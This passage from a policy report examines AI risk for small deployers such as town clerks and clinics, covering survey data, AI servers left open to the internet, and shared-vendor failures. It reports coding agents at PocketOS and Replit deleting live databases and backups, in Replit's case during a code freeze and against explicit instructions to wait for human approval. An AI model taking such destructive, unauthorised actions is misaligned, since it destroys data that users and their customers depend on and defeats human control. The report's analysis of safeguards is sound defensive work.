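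The institute also cites a study by the research firm IDC and Salesforce, which sells AI agents. In that study, which included federal agencies, 82 percent of governments used agents. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much for an average of their results to be useful. Towns with a single clerk have no human resources manager to answer the first survey, and they probably made up little of the second.

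Small companies have already had serious incidents. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to the company's cloud provider. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the 30-hour outage also disrupted PocketOS's customers.

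Leib (2026) wrote in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that most of those customers are car rental companies. PocketOS and its cloud provider later said the data had been restored, so the lasting damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. But a rental company that had never used AI could still have had 30 hours of trouble because its software supplier used it. The calculation above assumes that a town without AI has no problem, which is too optimistic if the town's vendors use agents.

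A written instruction may not be enough to prevent this. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur using the agent, Jason Lemkin, was running an experiment, but an office manager could easily rely on the same kind of instruction.

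Limits on access give firmer protection. The clerk could give an agent its own login that can read bills but not change them, require her approval for payments, and keep a backup that the agent's login can't delete. She would need some technical help to set this up. Using an agent would also change the order of the ladder of practices for her office, because she needs a way to limit and undo its actions before she turns it on. With a chatbot, a written rule is a sensible first step, and the ability to stop the system can wait.

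### AI services left open to the internet

Some organisations run an AI model on their own computer instead of using an online service. A clinic might do this to keep patients' notes in the building. But if the network settings are wrong, strangers can use the model over the internet.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such computers by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days they found about 175,000 in 130 countries, all running the same popular program. More than a third turned up only once, but a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half had AI that could do more than write text, such as run code or connect to other systems. An outsider could use an open computer at its owner's expense, and in the worst cases might reach the owner's data.

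The researchers couldn't tell how many of the owners were small deployers. Over half of the computers were on telecom networks that include home internet connections, where a hobbyist and a two-person accounting office can look the same from outside. For nearly a fifth of the computers, they couldn't classify the type of network. Even if each of the 175,000 computers belonged to a different American small business, only about 0.5 percent of those businesses would be affected, so the problem is probably rare among them.

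A model on the clinic's own computer is also easy to miss. The provider of an online service can watch for abuse and close an account, but nobody does that for a local model. The clinic didn't buy a subscription, so the model may not appear on a list of tools drawn up from invoices. SentinelLABS points out that security teams often can't reach the owner of a computer on a home network, and have no contract with the owner if they can. An internet provider or a risk pool that already has the owner's phone number could pass on a warning more easily.

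### How much do the smallest deployers matter?

In the first table, places with under 5,000 people have less than 8 percent of the residents of all incorporated places, which is a reason not to worry much about small towns.

Most of what small offices do with AI also seems fairly harmless, and a minor error such as a clumsy sentence in a newsletter doesn't need an incident report. Well over half of Silva and colleagues' respondents mainly used AI to write, summarise or take meeting notes. Gerald Young of MissionSquare reported similar uses among state and local employees in ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*.

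*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares 30 cases of AI in federal, state and municipal government. Federal agencies mostly used it for surveillance, enforcement and other forms of control, while municipalities tended to use it to improve services and everyday operations. The study looks for patterns in selected cases that aren't meant to represent every government, so it can't establish how often a village uses AI for something riskier.

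Describing the typical use can also hide the dangerous one. If 95 of 100 small towns use AI only to draft letters and five use it to match faces, nearly all the risk of a wrongful arrest is in those five. A handful of the Pennsylvania respondents mentioned surveillance and identification. In ICMA's survey, 8 percent of local governments used AI in public safety, a category that also includes managing vehicle fleets. There is good evidence that some small deployers use AI for police work and water, but much less evidence of how often the AI systems fail.

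Drafting isn't always harmless, either, if a clerk pastes residents' account details into a personal chatbot account.

Small offices also have fewer staff to spare for recovery. If rebuilding a town's billing records takes 200 hours, a department of 20 people can split the work into ten hours each, but a single clerk would need five full weeks, with nobody left to run payroll or answer the phone. The 30-hour outage at PocketOS suggests how quickly this can become a crisis for a small organisation, although the company at least had software engineers.

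The best argument for worrying about small deployers is that many of them buy from the same companies, so counting them separately understates the risk. The average town with under 5,000 people has about 1,100 residents, but a fault in software used by 900 such towns could affect about as many people as live in Fort Worth, Texas.

If 5,000 towns buy their billing software from five vendors with 1,000 customers each, and each vendor has a 1 percent chance each year of releasing an update that miscalculates bills in all its towns, an average of 50 towns a year would be affected. The average would be the same if each town had its own separate 1 percent risk. But with shared vendors, about 95 percent of years (0.99⁵) would pass without a problem, and in the rest at least 1,000 towns would be affected at once. Neighbouring towns that might otherwise have lent a clerk would be busy with the same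 fault.

The evidence for this danger is suggestive so far. According to Young, about a third of public employees' AI use involves commercial AI built into widely used platforms. SentinelLABS found the same three model families at the top of every ranking of the exposed computers, and warned that one weakness could affect many of them together. An AI mistake at one supplier, PocketOS, did reach its customers, but the company was small and everyone noticed the fault immediately. No documented AI failure seems to have hit thousands of small governments at once.

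Shared software also makes repairs easier. A vendor can send out a correction the same way it sent out the bad update, without 1,000 councils having to meet. This is a reason to check the few products that most villages use rather than send a reviewer to every village.

The evidence supports the relaxed view of small deployers when they use AI for ordinary office writing and keep residents' records out of private accounts. It supports closer attention when AI helps decide whom to arrest, affects the water supply or can act on the office's accounts.

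Small deployers can also help find faults in software they share. If new software miscalculates three bills in a town, the clerk will probably blame the meters and correct the bills by hand. If this happens in 1,000 towns, 3,000 households get a wrong bill and the vendor may still not know. A risk pool that collected reports of these errors would have a good chance of noticing that all the towns used the same product.
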